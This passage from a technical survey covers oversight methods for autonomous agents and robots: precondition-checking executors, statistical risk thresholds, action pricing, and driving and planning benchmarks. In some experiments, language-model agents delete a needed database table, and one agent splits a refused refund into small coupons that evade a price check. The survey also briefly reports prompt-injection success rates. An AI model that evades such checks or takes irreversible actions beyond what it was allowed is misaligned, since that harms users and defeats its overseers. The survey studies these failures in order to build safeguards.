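| K-replanner | known to be true | known to be true |
| AKR | not known to be false | known to be true |

Huang and colleagues compare these acting rules, not the original programs. The original FF-Replan received the complete state of the world after every step, so no precondition was ever undecided. A more recent method, *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026), is closer to the K-replanner because it commits to a plan only if every precondition is an established fact or follows from established facts.

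### No irreversible action on a false precondition

The safety theorem is that AKR never carries out an irreversible action while one of its preconditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. It relies on these assumptions:

- The trusted facts are true at the start.
- Each action changes only what its description lists, and a reversible action attempted on a false precondition stops without changing anything.
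- Telemetry covers everything that can change by itself, and nothing changes between the reading and the action.
- Every definite result from a sensor is correct.

The proof is by induction. All the marks are correct at the start. Each update writes either a correct value or "undecided", which cannot be wrong, and statements that the action doesn't affect stay the same in the world and in the knowledge state, so the marks remain correct. An irreversible action needs every precondition to be marked true, so every precondition is true.

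Engineers therefore have to verify only the sensors and the descriptions of the actions, not the foundation model. The theorem doesn't require estimates of any probabilities, unlike the bounds on a plan's probability of failure.

### The least that checking can cost

A second theorem concerns any policy that bases its decisions only on the clock and the marks, and takes an irreversible action only when every precondition is marked true. Before taking that action, the policy must settle every undecided precondition. It can do so only with measurements, or with physical actions whose results the sensors then check. It must therefore spend at least as much time as the fastest set of measurements and physical actions that settles all the undecided preconditions.

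AKR uses only measurements, so it meets this lower bound unless a physical action could establish whether a precondition holds in less time. In the full simulations described below, it met the bound exactly in 17 of the 19 cases in which it took measurements before an irreversible action. In the other two, it spent more than 150 seconds when the bound was 65 seconds.

The bound does not include the time needed to get into position. In one delivery, the robot had already picked up the cargo when it needed to read a plate, which requires an empty gripper. Putting the cargo back, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes, although the reading itself took 5.7 seconds.

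If no set of measurements can meet the deadlines, the lower bound is infinite and no policy of this kind can take the action. An infinite bound certifies a hold, provided that the robot can measure every fact except Earth's approval at any time. The certificate applies to the blocked action, not to the whole mission. In two of three repair runs with an early Earth-set, the planner requested approval in time and completed the repair. In the third, it requested approval 107 seconds too late and the robot stopped. The certificate was correct by then, but a quicker planner would have completed the repair. AKR also stops after any refusal, so a planner that requested an unnecessary removal could end a mission that had another solution.

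### Why every run ends

The third theorem is that every run ends either with the goal verified or in a certified hold. It requires the safety theorem's assumptions and several more. Every action must have some minimum chance of working and of producing a definite result. There must always be a plan of limited length and a route to every measurement that is still possible. The planner must also find such a plan whenever one exists, which nobody can prove for a foundation model.

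The proof counts the undecided statements and adds the number of them that the robot has not yet guessed at. This total is at most twice the number of statements. If every action works, each round of planning either lowers the total, prepares a measurement that will lower it, or loses time to a missed deadline or an outside change. Only a limited number of rounds can go by in these ways, so the run ends within

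N = 4|P| + 2 × (number of measurements) + (number of outside changes) + 2

rounds, which is 1,523 for the repair missions. If actions sometimes fail, there is still some chance that the next N rounds all go well. The probability that the run never ends is therefore zero, just as someone who keeps rolling a die will eventually roll a six.

The bound is very loose. In 1,000 simulated missions where actions worked fully 84.7% of the time, the median was 4 rounds and the maximum was 25.

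### The trials

Huang and colleagues tested the rules in fast simulations and in full runs. In the fast simulations, a simple model of the base replaced the robot and a search program replaced the foundation model. In the full runs, a foundation model (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) controlled a rover in a detailed physics simulation. The researchers counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and at least one precondition was false, so the results measure how often failures occur but not how severe they are.

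In 21,000 fast simulations with correct observations, AKR took no hazardous action. In some of these, every inventory entry was false, and in others the experimenters corrupted every plan that contained an irreversible action. The simulations were designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the result mainly confirms that the program follows the rule.

The FF-Replan rule took a hazardous action in 7% of the same missions. Only seven of the sixteen mission types call for an irreversible action, so its failure rate on those was higher. Even with a planner that worked normally, only 48 of 1,938 plans with an irreversible action included a measurement before it, because this rule does not require one, so the corrupted plans did not cause the failures. Like AKR, the K-replanner rule took no hazardous action, since it treats irreversible actions the same way, but AKR is faster.

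The 58 full runs are a better test, because the foundation model made its own mistakes. It proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the experimenters inserted four more such proposals. AKR held back all 23, and no run contained a hazardous action. Under the FF-Replan rule, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. In six of these, it tried to put cargo on an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot couldn't retrieve it. Still, 58 runs are not many, since a method that failed in 5% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 58 without a failure.

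To compare speed, Huang and colleagues divided each run's time by that of the fastest successful run on the same mission. Over 27 runs per rule, the median ratio was 1.10 for AKR, 1.13 for the FF-Replan rule and 1.50 for the K-replanner rule. The K-replanner rule's extra measurements took little time, but its median run needed 32 physical actions, compared with 24 for AKR. The K-replanner rule's caution also trapped the robot in some fast simulations. The robot needed an empty gripper to read a plate, but the rule didn't let it put anything down until it had confirmed that a stand was free.

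These times exclude planning by the foundation model, because the experimenters paused the clock while the model ran. In the median AKR run, planning took another 744 seconds, which is a serious delay if Earth sets after 925 seconds.

AKR completed 20 of 21 runs on missions with unexpected problems. Two established systems for running spacecraft procedures completed none of these missions, because nobody had written procedures for the problems. Engineers then revised the procedures for six of the missions. One system completed four of the six after 39 minutes of revision, and the other completed all six after revisions that took under four hours. On routine missions, the simpler of the two established systems completed all seven, and AKR completed 19 of 21 runs. AKR's median delivery took 1,201 seconds, compared with 464 for the simpler system.

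The theorems do not explain the 20 successes. In most of these missions, the executor's statements did not describe the cause of the fault, so the third theorem's assumptions did not hold and success depended on the foundation model's diagnosis.

### When observations are wrong

In the full runs, 40 of 5,537 sensor readings (0.7%) were wrong. To test the effect of such errors, Huang and colleagues flipped readings at random in the fast simulations. AKR took no hazardous action in 5,000 missions with error rates of up to 2%. It took hazardous actions in 2 of every 1,000 missions at an error rate of 5%, and in 4 of every 1,000 at 10%. Hazardous actions were rare because an error is dangerous only if it marks a false precondition of an irreversible action as true.

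Results may be worse in practice than in these simulations. The simulations used accurate inventories and uncorrupted plans, so they don't test what happens when several faults occur together. The simulated errors were also independent, whereas low sunlight at the pole could make a camera misread the same plate every time. AKR does not normally repeat a measurement once it has settled a precondition, so it would miss even an error that a second reading could correct.

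### Who labels the actions

The safety theorem covers only the actions someone has labelled irreversible and the preconditions someone has listed. If the engineers had omitted the precondition that a stand must be empty, the executor could have approved a handover onto an occupied stand without contradicting the theorem.

Actions labelled reversible can also do lasting harm. The robot dropped items in 10 of 196 attempts to pick up or place something. In five of AKR's 58 runs, an item ended up where the robot could not retrieve it, and the planner gave up. None of these runs counts as hazardous, because picking up and placing are reversible when they work as intended. The database agent's deletion likewise counts as reversible when there is a backup, so AKR would let the agent delete records on an unconfirmed guess, even though this backup fails after a quarter of mistakes. Making the backup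 copy also counts as reversible, although a leak from it cannot be undone.

Software can help label actions as reversible or irreversible. Daum and colleagues' program takes all the states that an action could have produced and searches for a plan that leads from each one back to the state that preceded it. The plan can include observations and branches. For example, to undo switching off an instrument, a satellite has to switch it on again and recalibrate it, and how it does so depends on where the satellite is pointing.

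Automatic tests often cannot determine whether an action is reversible. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. They certified 158 as irreversible and found a possible way to undo 900, but could not classify the other 813. Only 383 of the 900 had a guaranteed way to undo them with a known maximum cost.

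That maximum cost matters because undoing an action can be expensive. In Canonaco and colleagues' example, a shopping agent places an order. Getting back to a full cart costs at least 3 if the order has not shipped and at least 12 if it has. There is no maximum, because the item may repeatedly go out of stock before the agent can put it back in the cart. They suggest that an agent ask a person before taking any action if the cost of undoing it has no acceptable maximum. This would catch some actions that a simple division into reversible and irreversible misses.

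### When holding does harm

AKR treats a certified hold as an acceptable end to a mission, however much harm the delay does. In the simulated repair, Earth stays below the horizon for 13.4 days, and the power unit may be off throughout. Suppose each day without power is a loss of 1, a removal that Earth would have refused is a loss of 100, and the chance of a refusal is 5% (invented figures). If the power stays off the whole time, waiting has a loss of 13.4, while going ahead has an expected loss of 5. AKR would still wait, because approval is a strict requirement.

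That is reasonable, since a robot should not decide when it needs permission. But the rule also causes losses while the robot waits, and the people who set it should take them into account. They could, for instance, approve some removals before the link to Earth closes.

Waiting can also destroy the robot. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) plans routes for a solar-powered rover that sometimes stops because of a random fault. Each fault delays the rover for a fixed time while it recovers or people on Earth intervene, and the planner limits the resulting risk to the mission. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) calculates what such a rover should do from each possible position to have the best chance of reaching safety with enough battery charge. For a rover in permanent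 shadow, holding until the battery is empty is irreversible. Before holding, an executor for such a rover would have to check that the battery could last until help or sunlight arrived.

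## Statistical guarantees for single actions and for whole runs

The lunar robot's guarantee required engineers to describe every action and its preconditions. Operators of a software agent seldom have such descriptions, but they often have a log of past actions and which ones did harm. They can use statistics to derive a guarantee from this log without modeling how the tools work, provided that future actions resemble the logged ones.

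### Choosing a safeguard for each call

*CASEL*, from October 2026, describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each tool call it picks one of six responses: run the call directly, verify it first, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify the request, ask a person for approval, or abstain.

The program estimates the probability p that the call is wrong and the consequence c if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It calibrates p on past calls, so that about 10% of the calls it rates at 10% really are wrong. The consequence comes from a fixed severity rating for the tool, scaled by how many records or how much money the call affects. If the request is ambiguous the program asks for clarification, and if its information is stale it checks again. Otherwise it picks the response m with the lowest cost:

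J(m) = γ(m) × p × c + λ × k(m) + μ × q(m).

Here γ(m) is the share of the risk (expected loss) that remains after response m, k(m) is the computing the response needs, and q(m) is the burden it puts on people. The weights λ and μ put computing and human effort on the same scale as harm.

Suppose the call is the record deletion, its mistake probability is 0.08, and losing the records counts as the worst consequence (c = 1). The table uses the paper's simulator values, with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015.

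| Response | Remaining risk | Cost of the response | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run directly | 0.0800 | 0 | 0.0800 |
| Verify | 0.0336 | 0.0200 | 0.0536 |
| Sandbox | 0.0120 | 0.0326 | 0.0446 |
| Human approval | 0.0032 | 0.0538 | 0.0570 |

The sandbox scores best under the formula, but the simulator allows it only for reversible actions, so the program verifies the deletion if there is no backup. On the earlier scale, where a lost batch counts as a loss of 100, verification leaves an expected loss of 3.36, above the operators' limit of 3. The formula weighs harm against effort and doesn't enforce a limit. Its result also depends on the weights. With the weights from the paper's main simulation, both about 0.58 times as large, the program would have sent the same deletion to a person.

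### Certifying a threshold

Operators can add a limit by letting a call run directly only if its estimated risk, p × c, is at most some threshold. They want the calls that run directly to have a true average loss R of at most ε. The log gives them an observed average R̂ over n such calls, but R̂ may be lower than R by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely that is. For n independent losses between 0 and 1,

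P(R − R̂ ≥ s) ≤ e^(−2ns²).

The operators will compare K thresholds and choose the most permissive one that passes, so they need protection against luck at every threshold. If they accept a total error probability of δ, they can allow each threshold δ/K. Setting e^(−2ns²) equal to δ/K gives the slack

s = √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ).

By the union bound (Boole's inequality), the probability that the log understates the loss by more than the slack at one or more of the K thresholds is at most K × δ/K = δ. This proves CASEL's threshold theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold with R̂ + s ≤ ε has a true average loss of at most ε. The theorem holds even if the estimates of p and c are poor, although fewer calls will then qualify. It requires that the log record the actual losses correctly and that the operators fix the thresholds before they see the log.

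The paper tested the rule with 20 thresholds, an error probability of 10% and 40,000 logged calls, of which about 27,600 would have run directly without a threshold. The slack is then

√( ln(200) / 55,200 ) ≈ 0.0098.

The true average loss of these calls was 0.0048, so the rule could certify them only for limits above about 0.0146. It certified them at a limit of 0.015, but at 0.014 it had to send more calls to other safeguards. The true average loss did not exceed the limit in any test.

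### Very rare harms

A slack of 0.01 is far too large when the losses are catastrophes. Even if none of the 27,600 calls had done any harm, the theorem would only certify an average loss of about 0.01, which allows one total loss per hundred calls. The slack is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calls, so certifying 0.001 would take at least 2.6 million calls, and certifying 0.0001 would take 265 million.

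Hoeffding's inequality gives an unnecessarily weak bound here. If the true average loss were R, the chance of seeing no loss in n calls would be at most (1 − R)ⁿ. Operators who decide beforehand to accept a threshold only if its log shows no losses can therefore certify an average loss of at most about 0.0002 after 27,600 harmless calls. Certifying one in a million would still take 5.3 million harmless calls. For harms rarer than that, operators need some other protection, such as withholding the permissions the agent would need to cause them.

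### When the guarantee fails

Calls in the same run tend to fail together, for example because the agent misunderstood the task. Suppose the 27,600 calls came from 1,380 runs of 20 calls, and in each run either all the calls failed or none did. The log would then contain only 1,380 independent observations, and the correct slack would be 0.044 instead of 0.0098. CASEL avoids this dependence by logging one random call from each run. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate thresholds for different kinds of field within a tool call. Its main results use every field, which the paper acknowledges can overstate the amount of evidence.

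The guarantee also fails if future calls come from a different distribution than the log. A new tool, a different group of users, an attacker or an update to the agent can change the distribution. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one control policy isn't directly valid for the next. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) adds that once the distribution changes, no method can certify the same risk without an assumption that connects the old conditions to the new ones.

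Further selection among the calls that pass the threshold can raise the average loss, which is easier to miss. Suppose 1,000 calls pass with a total loss of 5, an average of 0.005 per call. If another rule then runs only 100 of them directly, and these include all the harmful ones, the average loss for those 100 is 0.05. CASEL's cost formula is a rule of this kind, so the paper applies the threshold test to the calls that the complete program would run directly.

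An agent that tries out plans in its decision loop also makes a selection. If it tests 20 plans in 200 independent runs each, and every plan fails 2% of the time, there is an 85% chance that at least one plan fails no more than once and so appears to have a risk of 0.5% or less. Operators can correct for this by including in K every plan the agent might try, but they have to list the plans before they look at the data. Raising K from 20 to 2,000 only raises the slack from 0.0098 to 0.013.

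*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same bias when an agent replaces its whole policy. The method starts from a policy known to be safe and uses that policy's data to decide how far the new policy may depart from it. The guarantee limits the expected risk, averaged over the data sets the agent might have collected, so an unlucky data set can still lead to a policy whose risk is above the limit. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims to make that outcome unlikely by adding a margin for the largest underestimate of risk among all the candidate policies, but it proves the result only as the amount of data grows to infinity.

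### From one action to a whole run

If an agent takes 20 independent actions that each fail with probability 1%, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

If each action's risk is at most 0.05%, Boole's inequality guarantees that the run's risk is at most 1%, however the failures are related. Certifying such a low risk for each action takes a very large log.

One alternative is to treat a whole run as a single record, as Opoku and Banahene do. Their program combines the risk scores of a run's steps into one score and accepts the run if that score is at most a threshold. From n past runs, it chooses the highest threshold for which

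(1 + number of accepted failures) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 499 past runs and a limit of 8%, the log may contain up to 39 accepted failures. Only whole runs have to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

The correction is much smaller than Hoeffding's slack because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over possible logs, whereas CASEL's holds for the operators' own log with high probability. It also limits accepted failures as a share of all runs, so an agent that accepts only 15% of its runs could meet the 8% limit even if more than half of those fail. In 20 repetitions of a simulation in which conditions worsened, checking only the final answer led to accepted failures in 11.0% of runs, compared with 2.4% when the program scored the whole run.

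A score for a finished run comes too late to stop an irreversible action. Opoku and Banahene therefore add an alarm that can go off during a run, and prove a limit on the probability of a false alarm but not on that of a missed alarm.

### A budget for the run

Operators can instead give each run a budget B for expected loss. CASEL has an optional ledger that charges every directly executed call its estimated risk and stops direct execution when the next charge would exceed the budget. The theorem is that if

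expected loss of each direct call, given everything known at the time ≤ its charge,

and the charges in a run never add up to more than B, then the expected total loss from direct calls is at most B. The proof only adds up expected values, so the calls don't have to be independent.

Good calibration isn't enough to satisfy the premise. Suppose database searches and edits are equally common, and the program estimates an expected loss of 0.02 for each call, but the true values are 0.01 for searches and 0.03 for edits. The estimate is right on average but too low for every edit. A run of 20 edits would be charged 0.4 and have an expected loss of 0.6. Such errors may not cancel out over many runs either, because the program is more likely to run a call directly when its estimated risk is low, and some of those estimates are too low. In the paper's tests, the true expected loss was above the charge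 for 54% of direct calls, and the loss from direct calls exceeded a budget of 0.04 by 10%.

The theorem holds only if the charge is high enough in each individual case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that, for predictions, exact guarantees for individual cases are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. A program can always charge enough by charging the full consequence c, as though every call were certain to fail, but a budget of 0.08 would then allow only four calls with a consequence of 0.02. The ledger also omits the harm that remains after verification or approval, which was about half of all harm in the tests.

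### Pricing actions like an insurer

Two papers by Hao-Hsuan Chen from May 2026 treat the budget as an insurer's reserve. The mathematical one turns Chen's comparison with a safe default into a price:

max( 0, ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default) ),

where ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number. The main choice is the entropic risk measure,

ρ(L) = ln( E[e^(θL)] ) / θ.

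The risk-adjusted loss is close to the expected loss when θ is small and approaches the worst case as θ grows. If the safe default is to record the proposed deletion without carrying it out, and this causes no loss, then at θ = 0.02 the deletion has a risk-adjusted loss of 20.6, compared with an expected loss of 8.

Chen requires ρ to be time-consistent, meaning that if one plan will be at least as risky as another whatever happens next, it must also be at least as risky now. The average of the worst outcomes can break this rule. Suppose a coin is tossed, and plan X loses 10 after heads and 0 after tails. Plan Y loses either 11 or 0 after heads, and either 1 or 0 after tails, with equal chances. Measured by the worst half of outcomes, Y is riskier after heads (11 against 10) and after tails (1 against 0). But before the toss, Y is rated safer, because the worst half of its four outcomes averages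 6 and X's averages 10. An agent using this measure would choose Y before the toss, then prefer X after either result. Applying the measure one step at a time, backwards from the end, removes the contradiction and gives 11 for Y and 10 for X.

*Insuring Every Action* turns the price into a working procedure:

1. The program calculates the price and adds a margin for estimation error.
2. If the sum fits within the remaining reserve, the program deducts it. Otherwise the agent takes the safe default or asks a person.
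3. Before the action runs, the program checks that the relevant data haven't changed since it set the price. If they have, it must price the action again or use the safe default.

The program returns nothing to the reserve when an action turns out to be harmless. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), by contrast, a running premium can fall during a session that only reads data.

The coverage bound assumes that, given the history so far, each action's extra loss stays within its deduction with probability at least 1 − αₛ, and that the values of αₛ add up to at most α. By the union bound, the total extra loss then stays within the total deduction at every point in the run with probability at least 1 − α. If α = 5% is split equally across 20 actions, each deduction must be sufficient in at least 99.75% of cases. A deduction of 20.6 for the deletion would be too small, because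 the loss is 100 in 8% of cases, so the program would have to deduct the full 100.

On the other hand, an action with a 0.2% chance of losing a million could meet the same assumption with a deduction of zero. Like a chance constraint, the bound limits how often losses exceed the reserve but not by how much. Chen also proves that the total price of the executed actions stays within the reserve if all the price estimates are high enough, but the actual loss can be much higher than the total price.

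Both results require price estimates that stay reliable while the agent reacts to them. Standard calibration assumes exchangeable data, and an agent that changes its behaviour in response to prices generally breaks that assumption. *Insuring Every Action* does not directly test its assumption about individual actions and leaves that test for later work. Chen also does not claim that pricing makes outcomes safer overall, since an agent might avoid a priced action by doing something worse.

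In the experiments, the size of the reserve largely determined whether the program blocked a harmful action or allowed it. Three language models proposed changes to a real database, including the deletion of a table that looked unused but was needed. With a reserve of 500, the program prevented the loss in all 30 runs because the reserve could not cover either of the harmful actions. With a reserve of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. Each deletion by the first two models caused a loss of 1,350. The losses stayed well within the roughly 6,400 reserved, as the bound is meant to ensure, but the bound did not prevent the deletions.

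An agent can also try to split a high-priced action into several low-priced ones. In one test, the program refused a $500 refund priced at 675 but allowed ten $50 coupons, each priced at zero. The solution is to price the cumulative amount E paid to a customer, here at 1.5 × (E − 50) once E is above 50. The price of each payment is then the increase in this cumulative price, so the ten coupons' prices also add up to 675. The program must price all ten before it issues the first, or some will get through. Chen proves that splitting cannot lower the total price within one account and time window, but the proof doesn't cover an agent that spreads payments over several accounts.

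### CASEL's simulation

CASEL's simulation compares rules for choosing safeguards that all use the same amount of computing. It has 20 repetitions, each with 6,000 test runs of 20 calls. Of these calls, 58% only read data, 28% make reversible changes and 14% are irreversible. A run counts as harmful if at least one failed call has a consequence of 0.45 or more, so the share of harmful runs is a probability of failure. The table also gives the mean harm per run, which is an expected loss.

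| Rule | Harmful runs | Mean harm per run | Calls sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank calls by probability of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Rank calls by probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 0% |
| CASEL with a run budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 4.3% |

Without safeguards, 32.76% of runs were harmful. Taking consequences into account clearly reduced harm. The cost formula did not reduce harm further than ranking calls by probability × consequence, but it sent about 30% fewer calls to people.

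When the program was restricted to verification, it lost the benefit of matching its response to each call's reversibility, and harmful runs more than doubled. The run budget also made results worse because, once the ledger was full, the program used its computing on low-risk calls late in the run and had less left for dangerous ones.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* that a shared budget helps. Their program samples possible outcomes of the next step, combines them into a risk estimate that gives the most weight to the worst ones, and compares that estimate with the remaining budget. With one language model, attacks that inserted malicious instructions succeeded 87.75% of the time without a defence and 43.5% with the program. Removing the budget brought the figure back to 87.75%, but it also removed the check that rejects dangerous steps. The comparison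 therefore doesn't show whether one budget for the whole run is better than a separate limit for each step.

CASEL's simulation assumes that verification removes 58% of the risk, the sandbox 85% and human approval 96%. The lower figure for verification largely explains why verifying every call still left 15.47% of runs harmful. The simulation also assumes that each safeguard works equally well on every call it applies to, which may not be true of real checks such as the one on the record deletion.

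When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every safeguard, CASEL's harmful runs rose from 7.02% to 21.0%. Ranking by probability of failure still did worse, at 24.3%. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which rule to prefer than about how much harm an agent would do in real use. The researchers plan to measure the effectiveness of real verifiers and rollbacks.

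## Simulation experiments with vehicles and robots

Researchers can run a car many times in a simulator to measure how often it stops and how much later it arrives. A proof that the car can always stop doesn't show either. They can also compare the car's risk estimates with the collisions that follow. CASEL's simulation had to assume how much harm each safeguard prevents, whereas in a driving simulator the harm prevented depends on how the cars move.

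### Comparing estimated risk with collisions

In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) turn a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool of safety engineers, into a running estimate of accident risk. The diagram has threats on the left, accidents on the right and loss of control in the middle, with barriers on the paths between them. In their main example, a simulated car may meet a pedestrian or a slow vehicle. Its camera-based controller is the first barrier, and an emergency brake that relies on radar is the second. The formula is

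collisions per minute = t × (1 − c) × (1 − e),

where t is the number of threats per minute, c is the probability that the controller slows down in time, and e is the probability that the emergency brake works. With two threats per minute, c = 0.8 and e = 0.5 (invented figures), the car would have 0.2 collisions per minute. If glare lowered c to 0.5, the rate would rise to 0.5. Monitors look for blurred, blocked or unfamiliar camera images, and the program adjusts c accordingly. Rain or a radar fault lowers e. The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently under given conditions, which is plausible here because they use different sensors.

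Hartsell and colleagues compared the estimated collision rates with the collisions in 608 simulated runs with varying weather and camera faults. The observed collisions were about 26 trillion times as probable under the changing estimate as under a constant rate set to the true average. (They give the "likelihood ratio" as 30.9, but this is the difference between the log-likelihoods.) Spread over 608 runs, the advantage is only about 5% per run. The estimate therefore distinguishes safer conditions from more dangerous ones, but it is a weak guide to any single run. It also tended to be too high when it exceeded one collision per minute.

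The formula takes 0.3 milliseconds to calculate, but the monitors lengthen each cycle of the car's software from 0.02 to 0.22 seconds. The estimate covers only how often collisions happen, and Hartsell and colleagues left changes in severity for later work.

The second example from Hartsell and colleagues is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. In the one run they illustrate, a thruster lost power after 45 seconds and the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25. A separate fault detector, rather than the risk estimate, then prompted the vehicle to redistribute the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. One run cannot establish that the vehicle would hit fewer obstacles. They suggested using the estimate to trigger contingency plans but did not test this.

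More recent systems respond to danger as well as detecting it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey of ways to recognise situations unlike a system's training data, describes several. In AESOP, Sinha and colleagues use a language model to recognise an unfamiliar situation and select a fallback. A system by Musau and colleagues switches to a safety controller when a short forecast includes an unsafe state.

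### Preparing for hazards that nobody listed

A bow-tie diagram covers only the threats that engineers put in it. FORTRESS, which Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, uses foundation models to think of others. Because these models are slow, a drone consults them during normal flight:

1. A model that interprets images marks possible landing places, such as empty roofs. This takes about 6 seconds.
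2. A language model lists kinds of hazard, such as "high temperature" or "near human", in 4 to 16 seconds.
3. Another program measures how closely descriptions of safe scenes resemble each hazard, and sets a threshold that nearly all of them pass. This takes 4 to 5 seconds.

When an alarm goes off, the drone rules out places whose descriptions resemble a hazard too closely and plans a route to a landing place. This takes about 1.3 seconds, during which a drone flying at 10 m/s would cover 13 metres.

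Ganai and colleagues tested FORTRESS's hazard check with a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The check accepted a person and a ladder separately but flagged a person standing on a ladder, whom the robot might knock off. It caught 82% of the hazards and accepted 98% of the safe scenes. Asking the language model o4-mini about each scene caught every hazard, but it also rejected 30% of the safe scenes and took over two seconds per answer. Averaged over hazards and safe scenes, FORTRESS scored 90% and o4-mini 85%. FORTRESS's score depends heavily on which model compares the descriptions, and a model that does well in one setting may not do well in another. The model that scored 97% in a test with invented boating scenes scored only 73% with the robot.

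In simulated emergency landings in a city, FORTRESS produced a safe plan more than 90% of the time. When it failed, every roof had something dangerous on it. A planner based on AESOP flew close to fire engines and rooftop parties. Another planner kept four metres from every object, harmless or not, and often found no route.

All these landings began after the alarm. The experiments therefore do not measure how often a real drone would abandon its trip because of a false alarm, or continue because the alarm failed to go off.

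### Workable plans that leave out the precaution

FORTRESS asks language models directly for hazards. DESPITE, the benchmark for which Zhang and colleagues devised the danger counter, is a harder test because it checks whether a model notices a hazard when its task is only to write a plan. It has 12,279 tasks, and the main comparison uses 1,044 that a panel of seven models had found difficult. Each model receives the facts that make an action dangerous, such as a child near the table, but no warning of the danger. The results measure the probability of failure.

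| Model | Workable plans | Share of workable plans that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% |

The unsafe plans often omit a precaution. In one, a kitchen robot adds salt without checking how salty the dish already is. Tasks that need more extra actions to be safe were harder to complete safely, but they were no harder to complete when safety is left out of the measure.

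Zhang and colleagues wanted to separate planning skill from attention to danger, so they also executed the unworkable plans, setting the world to whatever state each step required, and counted how many avoided danger. Among 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by 27 percentage points but raised the share that avoided danger by only 4.5 points. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

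Social harms were harder to recognise than physical ones. GPT-5 produced a safe, workable plan for 87% of tasks with physical dangers, but only 64% of those with social dangers, such as invading someone's privacy or interrupting a church service. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks as distractions, GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but the share of its plans that were safe fell by 23 percentage points.

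These results matter for the decision loop because a planner that doesn't detect a risk has no basis for adding a contingency action. The percentages may not apply to current systems, since the models all date from 2025 or earlier and the tasks are unusually hard. On the other hand, the models received a complete and accurate description of the scene, which a real robot has to build from sensor data.

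### What caution costs in progress

Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, measured how much progress a car gives up by preparing for several possible intentions of other drivers. Their planner samples short paths that are acceptable under every intention, then continues each path with a separate branch for each intention. It updates the probability of each intention from observations of the other cars and favours short paths that suit the more likely ones. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, taken at the worst moment of the plan, so it measures expected loss at that moment rather than over the whole trip.

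They compared RACP with three simpler planners in 30 overtaking runs, 100 runs at a T-junction and 100 left turns at an intersection.

| Planner | Time to overtake | Distance at T-junction | Distance in left turn | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path that suits every intention | never overtook | 83.2 m | 29.2 m | 0% |
| Most likely intention only | 3.71 s | 96.6 m | 42.3 m | 2.7–3.9% |
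| Branches without updated probabilities | 4.46 s | 85.6 m | 37.7 m | 0% |
| RACP | 3.84 s | 91.3 m | 40.7 m | 0% |

RACP drove 10% further at the T-junction and 39% further in the left turn than the planner with one path for every intention. It covered only about 5% less distance than the planner that caused collisions. But it passed closer to other cars than the most cautious planner did (1.6 metres instead of 2.1 at the T-junction) and accelerated or braked more sharply.

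The evidence on collisions is weaker than the evidence on progress. A planner with a true collision rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision. The overconfident planner's collision rates are also hard to interpret. Mustafa and colleagues report 3.94% and 3.47% for sets of 100 runs. These can't be shares of the runs, which would be whole percentages, and they don't explain what they counted.

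The planner also uses an assumed time at which the others' intentions will become clear. Mustafa and colleagues set this to 2.4 seconds, and knowing the true time would have added only 0.4 metres at the T-junction. When they set it to 2 seconds or less, the car sometimes found no path within its risk limit and took the least risky one available, which exceeded the limit. They do not report how often this happened.

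The simulated drivers may have made RACP look better than it would on a road. In the overtaking runs, the other driver is more likely to choose manoeuvres that avoid the car's planned path. In one run, the car swerved towards the next lane, returned, and swerved again, and the other driver slowed down to let it in. A real driver might speed up or not notice. At the T-junction, the simulator picks each driver's manoeuvre from the same list that RACP plans for, so these runs don't test RACP against manoeuvres outside that list.

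### Why collision rates need fallback rates beside them

A robot that stops at the start of every task will never hit anything. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, therefore argue that researchers should always report how often a robot uses its fallbacks together with how often it collides. In their design, a learned model predicts the results of several possible actions and ranks them. A fixed set of safety rules, the shield, then removes any action that it does not permit. If no action is left, the robot has an ordered list of fallbacks:

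1. Brake to a stop.
2. Reverse to the last position from which it had a permitted action.
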